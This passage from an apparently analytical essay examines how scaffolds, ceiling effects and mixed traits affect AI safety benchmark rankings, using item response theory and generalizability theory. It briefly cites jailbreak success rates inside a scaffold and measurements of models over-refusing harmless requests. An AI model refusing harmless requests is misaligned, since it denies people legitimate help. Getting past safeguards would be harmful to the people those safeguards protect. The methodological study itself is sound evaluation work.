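The item now depends more on the skill in which B is stronger, though neither model's traits have changed. In this example, A leads as long as a<sub>2</sub> is less than 1.5 times a<sub>1</sub>. If A had more of both traits, it would lead for any positive discriminations.

Map-reduce may well have an effect that can reorder models. Under direct prompting, a BBQ item mostly tests how a model handles stereotypes and evidence. Under map-reduce, it also tests how well the model splits up a question and combines the partial replies into an answer letter.

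When a benchmark mixes items that measure different traits, a scaffold can reorder models by changing item difficulty alone. Suppose half the items are harmful requests and half are harmless prompts. Model A responds correctly to 90% of the harmful requests and 60% of the harmless prompts, and model B to 75% and 70%, so A leads overall by 75% to 72.5%. Now a scaffold makes refusing harmful requests 3 units easier for both models. A's lead on those items shrinks to one point, 99.4% to 98.4%, and B leads overall by 84.2% to 79.7%.

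A second trait is hard to distinguish from a model-specific shift using scores alone. If a scaffold makes items depend more on θ<sub>2</sub>, each model moves by an amount proportional to its θ<sub>2</sub>, and an analyst who fits a single trait will see those movements as different values of δ. Testing many models separately on the second trait could show whether it predicts which ones gain. A second trait is a realistic possibility for safety composites, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe their eight benchmarks.

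### Differential item functioning

Average scores can hide large changes in individual items. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when respondents from different groups have different chances of passing it despite having equal traits. Exam designers check for DIF when they compare groups of students. For scaffolds, the two groups can be responses under direct prompting and responses inside the scaffold.

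DIF is uniform if the item's difficulty differs between the groups, which gives one group the advantage at every trait level. If the discrimination differs, the DIF is nonuniform, and one group can have the advantage at low trait levels and the other at high trait levels. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, a common test, matches respondents on a measure such as total score and then compares the groups' odds of passing each item.

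Such comparisons need a reference point, usually some items that the scaffold doesn't affect. Making every item one unit harder changes θ − b by the same amount as lowering every model's trait by one unit, so you can't tell from response data alone whether a scaffold made the whole test harder or made all the models less safe.

Relative changes between items are easier to detect. Gringras's critic, for example, lowered accuracy on BBQ items whose passage contains the answer (-0.98 in log-odds) and raised it on ambiguous ones (+0.85). The increase looks tiny in percentage points only because accuracy on the ambiguous items was already so high. The two changes differ by about 1.8 log-odds units.

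If these shifts were the same for every model and BBQ measured one trait, they couldn't reverse the models' true order. An analyst looking for effects that can reverse it would have to test whether an item's shift differs between models. That requires many responses per item, and most safety evaluations collect only one from each model in each configuration.

### Many-facet models

The many-facet Rasch model estimates the effects of all the scaffolds together. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) traces it to Linacre (1989) and describes it as one of the most widely used IRT models for assessments that depend on raters. An essay's mark depends on the writer, the question and the strictness of the marker, so the model has a term for each. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses it to estimate the severity of human and AI raters of summaries.

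With safe or unsafe responses, and scaffolds in place of raters, the model becomes

ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ<sub>m</sub> − b<sub>j</sub> − c<sub>s</sub>

where c<sub>s</sub> is the severity of scaffold s. An analyst can use it to compare models that ran in different scaffolds, provided that enough models and scaffolds overlap.

The Rasch equation makes the strong assumption that the scaffold term is the same for every model, so it gives the same order in every scaffold, whatever the data look like. *Rating the Raters* (2026) treats this invariance as the purpose of Rasch measurement and regards poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the property under study. A single ranking from the fitted equation therefore doesn't show whether the order is stable. Instability would appear as misfit, such as a model that repeatedly scores below the equation's predictions in one scaffold.

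The alternative is to add the shift δ<sub>ms</sub> to the equation and estimate its size. A similar problem arises with human raters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* notes that assuming constant severity may be unrealistic when a rater is biased for or against particular people.

### Separate model and scaffold terms in agent benchmarks

Several research groups have fitted scaffold terms to agents' results on capability benchmarks. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used an additive version for coding agents:

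P(success) = σ(θ<sub>m</sub> + θ<sub>s</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>)

Here θ<sub>s</sub> is the ability that the scaffold contributes. The researchers hid the results of some model-scaffold combinations and predicted them from other combinations with the same model or scaffold. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random success receives a higher prediction than a random failure. The AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used only each task's average success rate. An IRT model fitted to all the results reached 0.949.

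Ge and colleagues also tried θ<sub>m</sub> + λ<sub>m</sub>θ<sub>s</sub>, in which λ<sub>m</sub> is each model's sensitivity to the scaffold. Unlike the additive version, this one allows a change of scaffold to reverse the ranking of two models. The two versions predicted held-out responses equally well, each with an AUC of 0.939.

This is some evidence that strong interactions were uncommon in the data, but it is only weak evidence about the order of closely matched models. The models' estimated abilities ranged from -5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an equation can predict most successes and failures without ranking similar models correctly. A single sensitivity per model also can't represent a model that does unusually well in one scaffold. In Ge and colleagues' combined analysis of four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once, which isn't enough to separate a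 scaffold's general effect from its effect on one model. They caution that additivity may break down as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

A second study found that scaffolds mattered even less. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds on scientific tasks in eight domains. They used IRT to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning from separate questions, then predicted success on the tasks from those estimates, the scaffold and the type of task. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%.

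That result doesn't rule out reversals either, because the three models were far apart in ability, with a gap of more than 5.3 standard units in reasoning in one domain. Both scaffolds were also simple tool-using loops. A scaffold effect that is tiny compared with that gap could still reorder two frontier models of similar ability.

Hardy and colleagues modeled the log-odds of success on each of their nine agent benchmarks as the sum of an overall level and terms for the model, the task, the scaffold, and the three pairwise interactions between them. Their formula for the reliability of a model ranking leaves out the scaffold term and the task-by-scaffold term because both shift all the models equally. It keeps the model-by-scaffold term, which adding more tasks doesn't reduce.

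Their pooled analysis also suggests that scaffolds often change which tasks an agent solves, with an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. Much of a scaffold's effect may therefore be a change in task difficulty shared by all models, which leaves their order intact on the log-odds scale. Inter-scaffold reliability ranged widely in the same study, so this is not equally true of every benchmark.

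Nobody seems to have fitted an IRT model with scaffold terms to safety data, although a less prominent study could exist. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Spagliardi and colleagues both calibrated their items without varying the scaffold, so their estimates can't show whether an item's difficulty changes when a model runs inside an agent, or for which models it changes.

Gringras's responses could support a first attempt at this analysis, since the same six models answered the same items in four configurations. Six models are too few to estimate each item's discrimination, so the analyst would have to assume that all items discriminate equally or borrow item parameters from a larger study. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the equal-discrimination assumption on all their benchmarks. Their own item parameters would help little, because their calibration doesn't include BBQ, XSTest or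 the sycophancy items, and it scored TruthfulQA differently.

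## How do ceiling effects and easy items distort a comparison?

When most models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, chance largely decides their order, and percentage points become a poor measure of how much a scaffold changed each model. This ceiling effect comes from items that nearly every model handles safely. A statistical model can spread the top scores out again, but it can't recover information that those items didn't provide.

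### Small gaps near the maximum

Suppose model A's true rate of safe responses is 98.5% and model B's is 98.0%, and each answers 400 items independently. On average, A gives 6 unsafe responses and B gives 8. These counts typically vary by two or three from one test to the next, so by chance B scores strictly higher about 25% of the time and ties with A about 9% of the time. If a coin toss settles the ties, B ranks first in about three tests out of ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting A's lead, an evaluator would need roughly 10,800 items per model.

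High scores can look precise because their standard errors are small, at 0.6 to 0.7 pp in this example. But near the maximum, the gaps between models shrink faster than the errors do. A and B differ by 0.29 in log-odds. If the same gap were centered on 50%, their true rates would be about 53.7% and 46.3%, and B would score higher only about 2% of the time. An item that a model handles safely 98% of the time provides only 8% as much Fisher information about the model as one it handles safely half the time.

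Easy items can also hide a scaffold's effect. If every model passes 300 of the 400 items, and A and B have true pass rates of 94% and 92% on the other 100, the easy items shrink this 2 pp gap to 0.5 pp overall. They don't change which model fails more often, so they mostly waste money. But if a scaffold lowers a model's pass rate on the harder items by 6 pp, its overall score falls by only 1.5 pp, which is within the 2 pp limit that Gringras used to call a scaffold equivalent to direct prompting.

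Gringras points out that a change of 2 percentage points means something different at 98% than at 70%. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of unsafe responses, while a fall from 70% to 68% raises it by about 7%. Gringras therefore also reports the equivalence test separately for each benchmark.

A ceiling can make a scaffold appear to reverse a ranking when the true order hasn't changed. If a scaffold lowers the log-odds of both A and B by 2, their true rates become 89.9% and 86.9%, and B scores higher only about 9% of the time. An evaluator who happened to see B ahead under direct prompting would then probably see A ahead in the scaffold, because the scaffold made the test hard enough to show the true order.

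### The same shift from different starting points

A shift of -1 in log-odds lowers one model's score from 95% to 87.5% and another's from 75% to 52.5%. The second model loses three times as many percentage points only because it started lower. A model that started at 99% would lose 1.7 points.

Gringras's experiment on review prompts shows how much this matters in real data. The table gives accuracy on the 300 TruthfulQA items with direct prompting and with the aggressive misconception check, and the last column gives the gains in log-odds.

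| Model | Direct prompting | Misconception check | Gain (pp) | Gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 69.0% | 87.7% | 18.7 | 1.16 |
| DeepSeek | 79.7% | 91.7% | 12.0 | 1.03 |
| Mistral | 83.7% | 90.0% | 6.3 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.7% | 97.0% | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 93.7% | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| Opus 4.6 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 0.4 | 0.27 |

DeepSeek gained nearly three times as many percentage points as Gemini, but their gains in log-odds are about the same. Mistral gained more than Gemini in percentage points but less in log-odds. Opus started with only five wrong answers and ended with four, so we can learn almost nothing from its gain about how it responds to the prompt. The log-odds figures are also uncertain. Gemini's gain has a standard error of about 0.4, so these data don't establish whether its true gain was larger than Mistral's.

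The same conversion weakens Gringras's claim that the aggressive bias check's effect on BBQ accuracy varied between models by an order of magnitude. Opus lost 2.3 pp and Mistral lost 22.0 pp, a ratio of almost ten. In log-odds, the losses are 0.51 and 1.37, a ratio of less than three. Mistral still seems more vulnerable, but much of the apparent difference comes from Opus starting at 96.3% and Mistral at 88.7%.

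### Removable interactions and crossovers

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered an imaginary memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall falls further in the second condition, but this does not establish that people forget faster in it, because recall is only an indirect measure of what remains in memory. Loftus drew four rising curves that could link the quality of a memory to the chance of a correct answer. With two of them, forgetting was faster in the second condition, with the third it was equally fast in both, and with the fourth it was slower.

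An interaction is removable if some increasing transformation of the scores makes it disappear. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example. On a 100 km drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two changes are equal when measured in speed but not in travel time, and both scales are valid.

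Whether map-reduce affected Opus and DeepSeek differently also depends on the scale. Their overall losses were nearly equal in percentage points, at 15.5 for Opus and 15.1 for DeepSeek. In log-odds, however, Opus lost 0.92 and DeepSeek 0.65. Opus's unsafe responses doubled, while DeepSeek's rose by half.

A crossover is an interaction that no increasing transformation of the scores can remove. Rank reversals are one example, because an increasing transformation never changes which of two scores is higher. A crossover can also occur without a reversal, when a scaffold raises one model's score and lowers another's. Map-reduce did this to Opus and Llama 4 on the sycophancy items. Opus stayed ahead, but the interaction remains after any increasing transformation because one model's score still rises and the other's still falls.

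Gringras's test for differences between models used logistic regression, which works in log-odds, so unequal starting points in percentage points can't by themselves explain the interaction it found. But the test assumes that the logistic curve is the right one. Loftus shows that if we know only that a curve is S-shaped, crossovers are the only interactions we can interpret safely.

Wagenmakers and colleagues add a borderline category for cases in which two conditions appear equal at one point and differ at another. They warn against calling the interaction nonremovable if the conditions appear equal only because the test was too easy or too hard, since such tests rarely detect small differences.

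This warning applies to the chemistry results of Lee and colleagues. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna both had an attack success rate of 2% without a scaffold, but 60% and 24% inside CACTUS. The test without a scaffold may have been too easy to show a difference that already existed, so these results don't establish that the scaffold created it. A rate of 2% on 50 requests is a single success, and the true rate could be anything from nearly 0% to about 11%. If the models were as far apart in log-odds without the scaffold as they are inside it, their true rates could be 4% and 0.9%, and one success each would be unsurprising.

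Researchers often overlook the distinction between removable and nonremovable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues gave 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, a questionnaire with three invented experiments, and only four recognised the removable interaction. They also reviewed a year of articles in the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified four of the 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each as nonremovable.

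### Choosing a scale

Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, argue that the right scale depends on the decision to be made. They simulated a company that tests a mentoring programme on remote and on-site staff. Mentoring cut the chance of quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The effect was larger for on-site staff in percentage points but larger for remote staff in log-odds. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible now would do better to mentor its on-site staff. If it expects their unusually high quitting rate to be temporary, the log-odds may be the better guide.

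A company that sends a million requests through a scaffold needs the difference in percentage points, because it can use that to calculate the number of additional unsafe responses, provided that its requests resemble the benchmark. Log-odds are a more sensible starting point for predicting what the scaffold will do on harder or easier items, since a shift in log-odds may stay roughly constant as difficulty changes. Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting results on several scales when more than one is defensible. Using item response theory (IRT) doesn't remove the need to choose a scale. Rohrer and Arslan cite research by von Hippel and Hamrock on whether gaps between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils grow over the summer, in which the conclusion depended on whether the analysis used the number of correct answers or IRT estimates.

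### Can IRT separate models at the ceiling?

Some safety benchmarks are saturated. Spagliardi and colleagues analysed the responses of 77 models to 1,000 Anthropic Red Team prompts, and 67 of the models scored above 95%, even though a response counted as safe only if the judge gave it the highest safety rating. On HarmBench, 19 of the 77 models scored at least 95%. But no model scored above 95% on AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 314 categories of risk, or on two multiple-choice benchmarks, SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP.

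On Anthropic Red Team, the fitted traits of the 67 high-scoring models range from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that item response theory (IRT) still distinguishes models whose raw scores are similar. For example, they say scores of 95.7% and 99.9% can differ by nearly five standard units of latent safety.

Those two scores correspond to 43 unsafe responses and 1. The gap of 4.2 pp is more than six standard errors, so the raw scores separate the two models even without IRT. Converting the raw scores to log-odds gives 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8. Most of the wide spread therefore probably comes from the logistic curve, which stretches the top of the scale, and not from new information about the models.

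The stretching also magnifies the effect of chance. If all the items were alike and had a discrimination of 1, going from two unsafe responses to one would raise a model's estimate by 0.69, while going from 44 to 43 would raise it by only 0.02. The standard error of an estimate would be roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of unsafe responses, or about 0.15 for the model with 43 and 1.0 for the model with one. Models with one and four unsafe responses would be 1.4 units apart, with a standard error of 1.1 for the difference. Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of a trait but don't report its value for these models.

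The phrase "standard units" is also misleading here, because five units on this scale are not five standard deviations of the actual models. The analysis assumes that traits follow a standard normal distribution, in which only about 12% of models would score above 1.19, but at least 87% do. This is probably because the assumed distribution of item difficulties is also centred on zero, so the fit has to raise the models' traits to account for their passing almost every item.

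IRT can still add something by taking account of which items a model failed. With the prior that Spagliardi and colleagues used, the estimated trait satisfies

θ = a<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>1</sub>) + a<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub> − P<sub>2</sub>) + … + a<sub>n</sub>(x<sub>n</sub> − P<sub>n</sub>)

where x is the scored response, a is the item's discrimination, and P is calculated at that θ. If two models each fail three items, the one that failed the less discriminating items gets the higher trait. But this is only useful if the discriminations are accurate. When three of the 77 models fail an item, its estimated discrimination depends heavily on which three they happen to be.

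IRT weighting mostly gives the same ranking as raw scores, with wider gaps, since the rank correlation between fitted traits and raw scores is at least 0.97. That correlation covers all the models tested on a benchmark and could be lower among those near the ceiling, but a different order there wouldn't necessarily be a better one. A useful test would be to fit the IRT model separately to two random halves of the prompts and compare the order of the 67 high-scoring models in each half.

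A score with more than two levels might help more. Spagliardi and colleagues label each response either safe or unsafe, which they acknowledge discards information about severity. Detailed instructions for a weapon count the same as a mildly inappropriate remark. With so few failures per model, their severity could matter more than their number.

### A narrow range can mean a ceiling

Gringras gave five models 60 BBQ items in two formats. Scores ranged from 90.0% to 96.7% in multiple choice and from 97.5% to 100% in open-ended form, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 6.7 to 2.5 percentage points. Gringras infers that the models differ on these items mainly in the multiple-choice format.

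Another possibility is that the open-ended version was too easy to show differences between the models. Each model gave 120 responses per format, so the 2.5 pp range represents three answers. Llama 4 gave three unsafe answers, GPT-5.2 and Mistral gave one each, and Opus and DeepSeek gave none. The open-ended comparison therefore depends on five unsafe answers out of 600. If two models were equally safe and gave three unsafe answers between them, all three would come from the same model a quarter of the time.

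The narrower range in open-ended form doesn't show that the models are more alike there, either. In log-odds, the multiple-choice range is about 1.2, while the open-ended range is infinite because a score of 100% has infinite log-odds. Adding half a response to each count, a common way to avoid infinities, gives a range of about 1.1 in multiple choice and 2.0 in open-ended form. With so few unsafe answers, the models could be nearly identical in open-ended form or further apart than in multiple choice.

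### Do higher scores fall further?

Evaluators might be able to predict which rankings will change if models near the ceiling lost more points under a scaffold. Gringras looked for this pattern by comparing each direct-prompting score with its change under map-reduce, for 23 model-benchmark combinations. Higher scores tended to fall further (rank correlation -0.41, p = 0.0495). This may be because map-reduce makes models reconsider answers they would otherwise have got right.

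However, the direct score enters both sides of this comparison, because the change is the map-reduce score minus the direct score. Let D be the direct score and S the map-reduce score. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of r, then

corr(D, S − D) = −√((1 − r)/2)

This formula is for the ordinary correlation, but the rank version behaves similarly. With r = 0.66, it gives -0.41. Any two equally spread sets of scores that agree only moderately well will therefore produce a negative correlation of about this size. The same effect appears in the other direction, since combinations with high map-reduce scores would tend to have scored lower under direct prompting. Sampling error in the direct scores probably contributes little, because most of them are based on about 500 to 800 items.

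The limits of the scale push the correlation in the same direction. A score of 95% can rise by at most 5 pp but has plenty of room to fall, while Llama 4's 11.0% on sycophancy had far more room to rise. Even a fault that affects every model identically can produce this pattern. If a scaffold replaced 20% of all answers with random guesses that were right a third of the time, a score of 95% would fall by 12.3 pp and a score of 40% by only 1.3 pp. The correlation between starting score and change would be exactly -1, even though no model had reconsidered its answers.

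The p-value is also less convincing than it looks, because the 23 combinations come from only six models and four benchmarks and so aren't independent. Under map-reduce, average scores fell by about 19 pp on TruthfulQA and 8 pp on BBQ, the two benchmarks with the highest starting scores. They rose by about 8 pp on the XSTest and OR-Bench mix and hardly changed on sycophancy. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect differences between these four benchmarks, which differ in many ways besides their starting scores.

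Gringras acknowledges that the direct score is part of both quantities being correlated and that the scale is bounded, and doesn't claim that the correlation identifies a cause. Comparing the change with the average of the two scores would improve the test, because that correlation is zero when both sets of scores are equally spread out. Analysing each benchmark separately and using log-odds would also help. As it stands, the correlation is a weak reason to expect a model with a high benchmark score to lose more in a scaffold than its rivals.

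## Is there one safety trait on which models can be ranked?

Models probably can't be ranked on one safety trait, because safety benchmarks seem to measure at least two traits that vary separately between models. One of these, the readiness to refuse, raises some safety scores and lowers others. An overall ranking therefore depends on which benchmarks an evaluator averages and how the evaluator weights them. It is unclear how unstable such a ranking is, because the main estimate for safety scores across scaffolds comes from only five models.

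### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether a single trait could account for scores on their eight safety benchmarks. They used IRT to estimate each model's trait on each benchmark separately, then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could produce the correlations between a set of scores. This part of the study covers the 134 of 192 models that had a valid score on every item.

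One factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted the correlations badly. Its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), a measure of misfit, was 0.32, and researchers usually want a value below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three and named them after the benchmarks that follow each one:

- Refusal strictness has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. The first three consist of harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful.
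- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. It is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health questions. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident that there are at least two factors, but say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. Some of their criteria favour three, but one favours two, and the RMSEA stays above 0.06 however many factors they add. They also fitted a multidimensional IRT model directly to the items. Adding a second trait greatly improved its predictions for models left out of the fit. A third trait added about half as much improvement, and a fourth added only a little. A criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured two traits.

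They are also cautious about the factor names, which they describe as summaries of the pattern and not necessarily validated constructs. In a post about the paper, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they "eyeballed" the names. Some of the groupings look odd. Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse, falls under truthfulness, and AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, helps define contextual harm. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring rule rather than a trait of the models.

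### Refusal strictness and the weights in an average

Models that do well on HarmBench tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard. Across the 134 models, the estimated traits for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, but their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between -0.67 and -0.77.

If each model refuses any request that seems more dangerous than its own threshold, a model with a lower threshold will refuse more harmful requests, which raises its HarmBench score, and more harmless ones, which lowers its OR-Bench-Hard score. A model could do well on both by telling the two kinds of request apart more accurately. The negative correlation between the scores suggests that these models differ more in their thresholds than in their accuracy.

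When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single trait to all the items, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were strongly related to it (0.92 and 0.90), while OR-Bench-Hard was negatively related (-0.64). A model that ranks high on this trait refuses more requests of every kind, so even the best single factor doesn't really measure safety.

This makes the ranking of models depend on how their scores are weighted in an average. For example, a hypothetical model called Strict refuses 94% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and answers 52% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard. A second hypothetical model, Lenient, refuses 80% and answers 70%. The table shows three ordinary ways to combine these scores.

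| Method | Weight on harmful requests | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all items (296 from HarmBench, 1,318 from OR-Bench-Hard) | 18% | 59.7% | 71.8% |
| Average the two benchmarks | 50% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Add SORRY-Bench, with the same scores as HarmBench, and average all three | 67% | 80.0% | 76.7% |

Strict leads by 14 percentage points on harmful requests and trails by 18 on harmless ones, so it ranks first whenever harmful requests get more than 18/(14 + 18), or 56%, of the weight. In the last row, adding a third benchmark reverses the order of the two models, even though it provides no new information about them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn about this double counting. Five of the eight benchmarks in their suite test refusal of harmful requests, and just one, OR-Bench-Hard, tests only over-refusal.

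An evaluator could make the average more coherent by reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that higher scores indicate more refusal on all three benchmarks. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this, the mean correlation between the benchmarks rose from -0.18 to 0.78. The models' ranking on a test of 25 selected items also matched their ranking on the full average more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79.

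However, the reversed average gives a model credit for refusing harmless questions, so it measures refusal strictness well but safety poorly. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability* illustrates the general point with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong.

### Several traits inside one benchmark

Reporting each benchmark separately avoids some of these problems, but a single benchmark can also mix traits. *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), fits a multidimensional IRT model to individual items. Ai2 applied it to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 items from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning, without using information about what each benchmark was meant to measure.

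The table shows how strongly some benchmark scores correlate with each dimension. It omits the signs of the correlations because the direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |

WildJailbreak combines 2,000 harmful prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards with 250 harmless ones. Ai2 found that the harmful prompts mostly track the safety dimension and the harmless ones mostly track general reasoning. The split is hard to see in the overall score because only 11% of the prompts are harmless, so a model that refused everything would score 89%.

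The BBQ result is more surprising, since BBQ is a standard test of social bias. Ai2 suggests that a low score may partly reflect trouble reasoning through the passage. That would fit Gringras's finding that BBQ scores fell when map-reduce broke the questions into fragments. But a correlation across models can't show that BBQ items require reasoning, because the developers of the models that reason best may also have done the most to reduce bias.

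The two studies differ on what over-refusal measures. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, it was the opposite end of refusal strictness, whereas in Ai2's analysis, scores on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts correlate with reasoning. The studies used different prompts and models, and only Ai2's suite includes reasoning benchmarks. Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that all the models it tested date from March 2025 or earlier.

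HarmBench may not measure a single trait either. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the responses of 81 models from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run at Stanford. HarmBench has three kinds of item: direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them, first with one trait and then with a separate trait for each kind of item. Using separate traits raised the average predicted probability of the actual responses (a geometric mean) from about 72% to 77%.

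Most of the difference seems to come from the copyright items. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79 with each other, but only at 0.45 and 0.60 with the copyright trait. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces song lyrics depends mostly on what it memorised in training. Ai2 found that the copyright items were much less related to safety than the rest of HarmBench. When Stewart and colleagues removed these items, two traits still predicted better than one, but the typical probability rose by only about one percentage point.

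Mixing these items can create misleading differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on overall HarmBench performance and found 13 items on which the two groups still differed. When they matched the models within each kind of item, only one remained. They caution that this matching may also hide real differences. Their sample was also small, with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

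### Generalizability theory

Factor analysis shows that benchmarks rank models differently, but not how much this affects an average over several benchmarks and scaffolds. Generalizability theory addresses that question. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook chapter, introduces it with a writing exam in which several raters mark each student's answers to several prompts. A student's average could change with different prompts or raters, and the theory provides a way to estimate how much each contributes to that variation.

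With models in place of students, and scaffolds and benchmarks in place of raters and prompts, a safety score is a sum of eight parts:

X<sub>msb</sub> = μ + ν<sub>m</sub> + ν<sub>s</sub> + ν<sub>b</sub> + ν<sub>ms</sub> + ν<sub>mb</sub> + ν<sub>sb</sub> + ν<sub>msb</sub>

Here μ is the overall mean, ν<sub>m</sub> is how far model m lies above or below it in general, and ν<sub>s</sub> and ν<sub>b</sub> are the effects that a scaffold and a benchmark have on all models. The terms with two letters in their subscripts are interactions. For example, ν<sub>mb</sub> is how much better or worse model m does on benchmark b than its general level and the benchmark's difficulty would predict. The last term contains everything else, including sampling error.

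Each part has a variance, written σ². If an evaluator averages each model's scores over n<sub>s</sub> scaffolds and n<sub>b</sub> benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²<sub>m</sub> / (σ²<sub>m</sub> + σ²<sub>ms</sub>/n<sub>s</sub> + σ²<sub>mb</sub>/n<sub>b</sub> + σ²<sub>msb</sub>/(n<sub>s</sub>n<sub>b</sub>))

G is the share of variation in the averages that reflects lasting differences between models. The formula leaves out σ²<sub>s</sub>, σ²<sub>b</sub> and σ²<sub>sb</sub> because those effects raise or lower every model's score by the same amount. Extra scaffolds can't make up for having too few benchmarks, since only a larger n<sub>b</sub> reduces the model-by-benchmark term.

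Gringras calculated G from 80 safety scores, one for each combination of the five models with complete data, four benchmarks and four configurations. G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

In percentage points, the estimated standard deviation of the lasting differences between models is about 2.6, while the error in a model's average has a standard deviation of about 4.5. If someone repeated the study on the same models with four new benchmarks and four new scaffolds, the old and new averages would have an expected correlation of about G. For normally distributed scores, the chance that a random pair of models keeps its order is then

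1/2 + arcsin(G)/π

For a G of 0.251 this is 58%, not much better than a coin toss. At the two ends of the interval it is 50% and 84%.

The estimate also changes a great deal with the choice of data:

| Data | G | 95% interval | Chance that a pair keeps its order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, five models | 0.251 | 0.000 to 0.879 | 58% |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 | 70% |
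| Before Gringras excluded invalid responses | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 | 50% |
| Six models, with a method that allows missing scores | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 | 62% |

The intervals are wide mainly because Gringras had only five models. G depends on the variance between systems, and the number of systems limits how precisely an analyst can estimate that variance, however many responses each system gives. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) explains this problem for benchmarks that use a language model as judge. Even with 42 systems and 350,000 judgments, Anand's uncertainty about this variance was larger than the estimate itself.

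So the 0.251 doesn't establish that an average safety score is unreliable. Gringras says the data are consistent with both a useless composite score and a very good one.

### Which variation can change the order

Gringras also broke down the variation in the scored responses by source. The last column of the table shows whether each source can change the order of models given the same tests in the same configurations.

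| Source | Share of variation | Can it reorder models? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% | No |
| Model by benchmark | 1.9% | Yes |
| Model | 1.5% | No, these are the lasting differences |
| Scaffold by benchmark | 1.5% | No |
| Model by scaffold | 0.5% | Yes |
| Scaffold | 0.5% | No |
| Residual | 77.6% | Yes, but most of it averages out |

The residual is large because each response is either safe or unsafe, and items within a benchmark differ in difficulty. Averaging over hundreds of items removes most of it. The residual also contains the three-way interaction between model, scaffold and benchmark, which is about 0.8% of the total and doesn't average out across items.

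Gringras emphasises that the benchmark explains about 33 times as much variation as the scaffold. That is a fair comparison of what moves the scores, but it doesn't measure changes in rankings. The benchmark's 15.1% share mostly reflects all the models doing much worse on sycophancy than on the other benchmarks. For rankings, the relevant comparison is between the model-by-benchmark interaction (1.9%) and the model-by-scaffold interaction (0.5%). On that measure, changing the benchmark disturbs the order about four times as much as changing the scaffold. The model-by-benchmark share is also larger than the 1.5% for lasting differences between models.

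Most of the doubt about the composite therefore seems to come from the benchmarks. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* describes a way to separate the two sources. An analyst who cares only about the conditions tested can treat them as fixed. The interaction between model and condition then counts as a real difference between models, and G rises, but the result no longer applies to other conditions.

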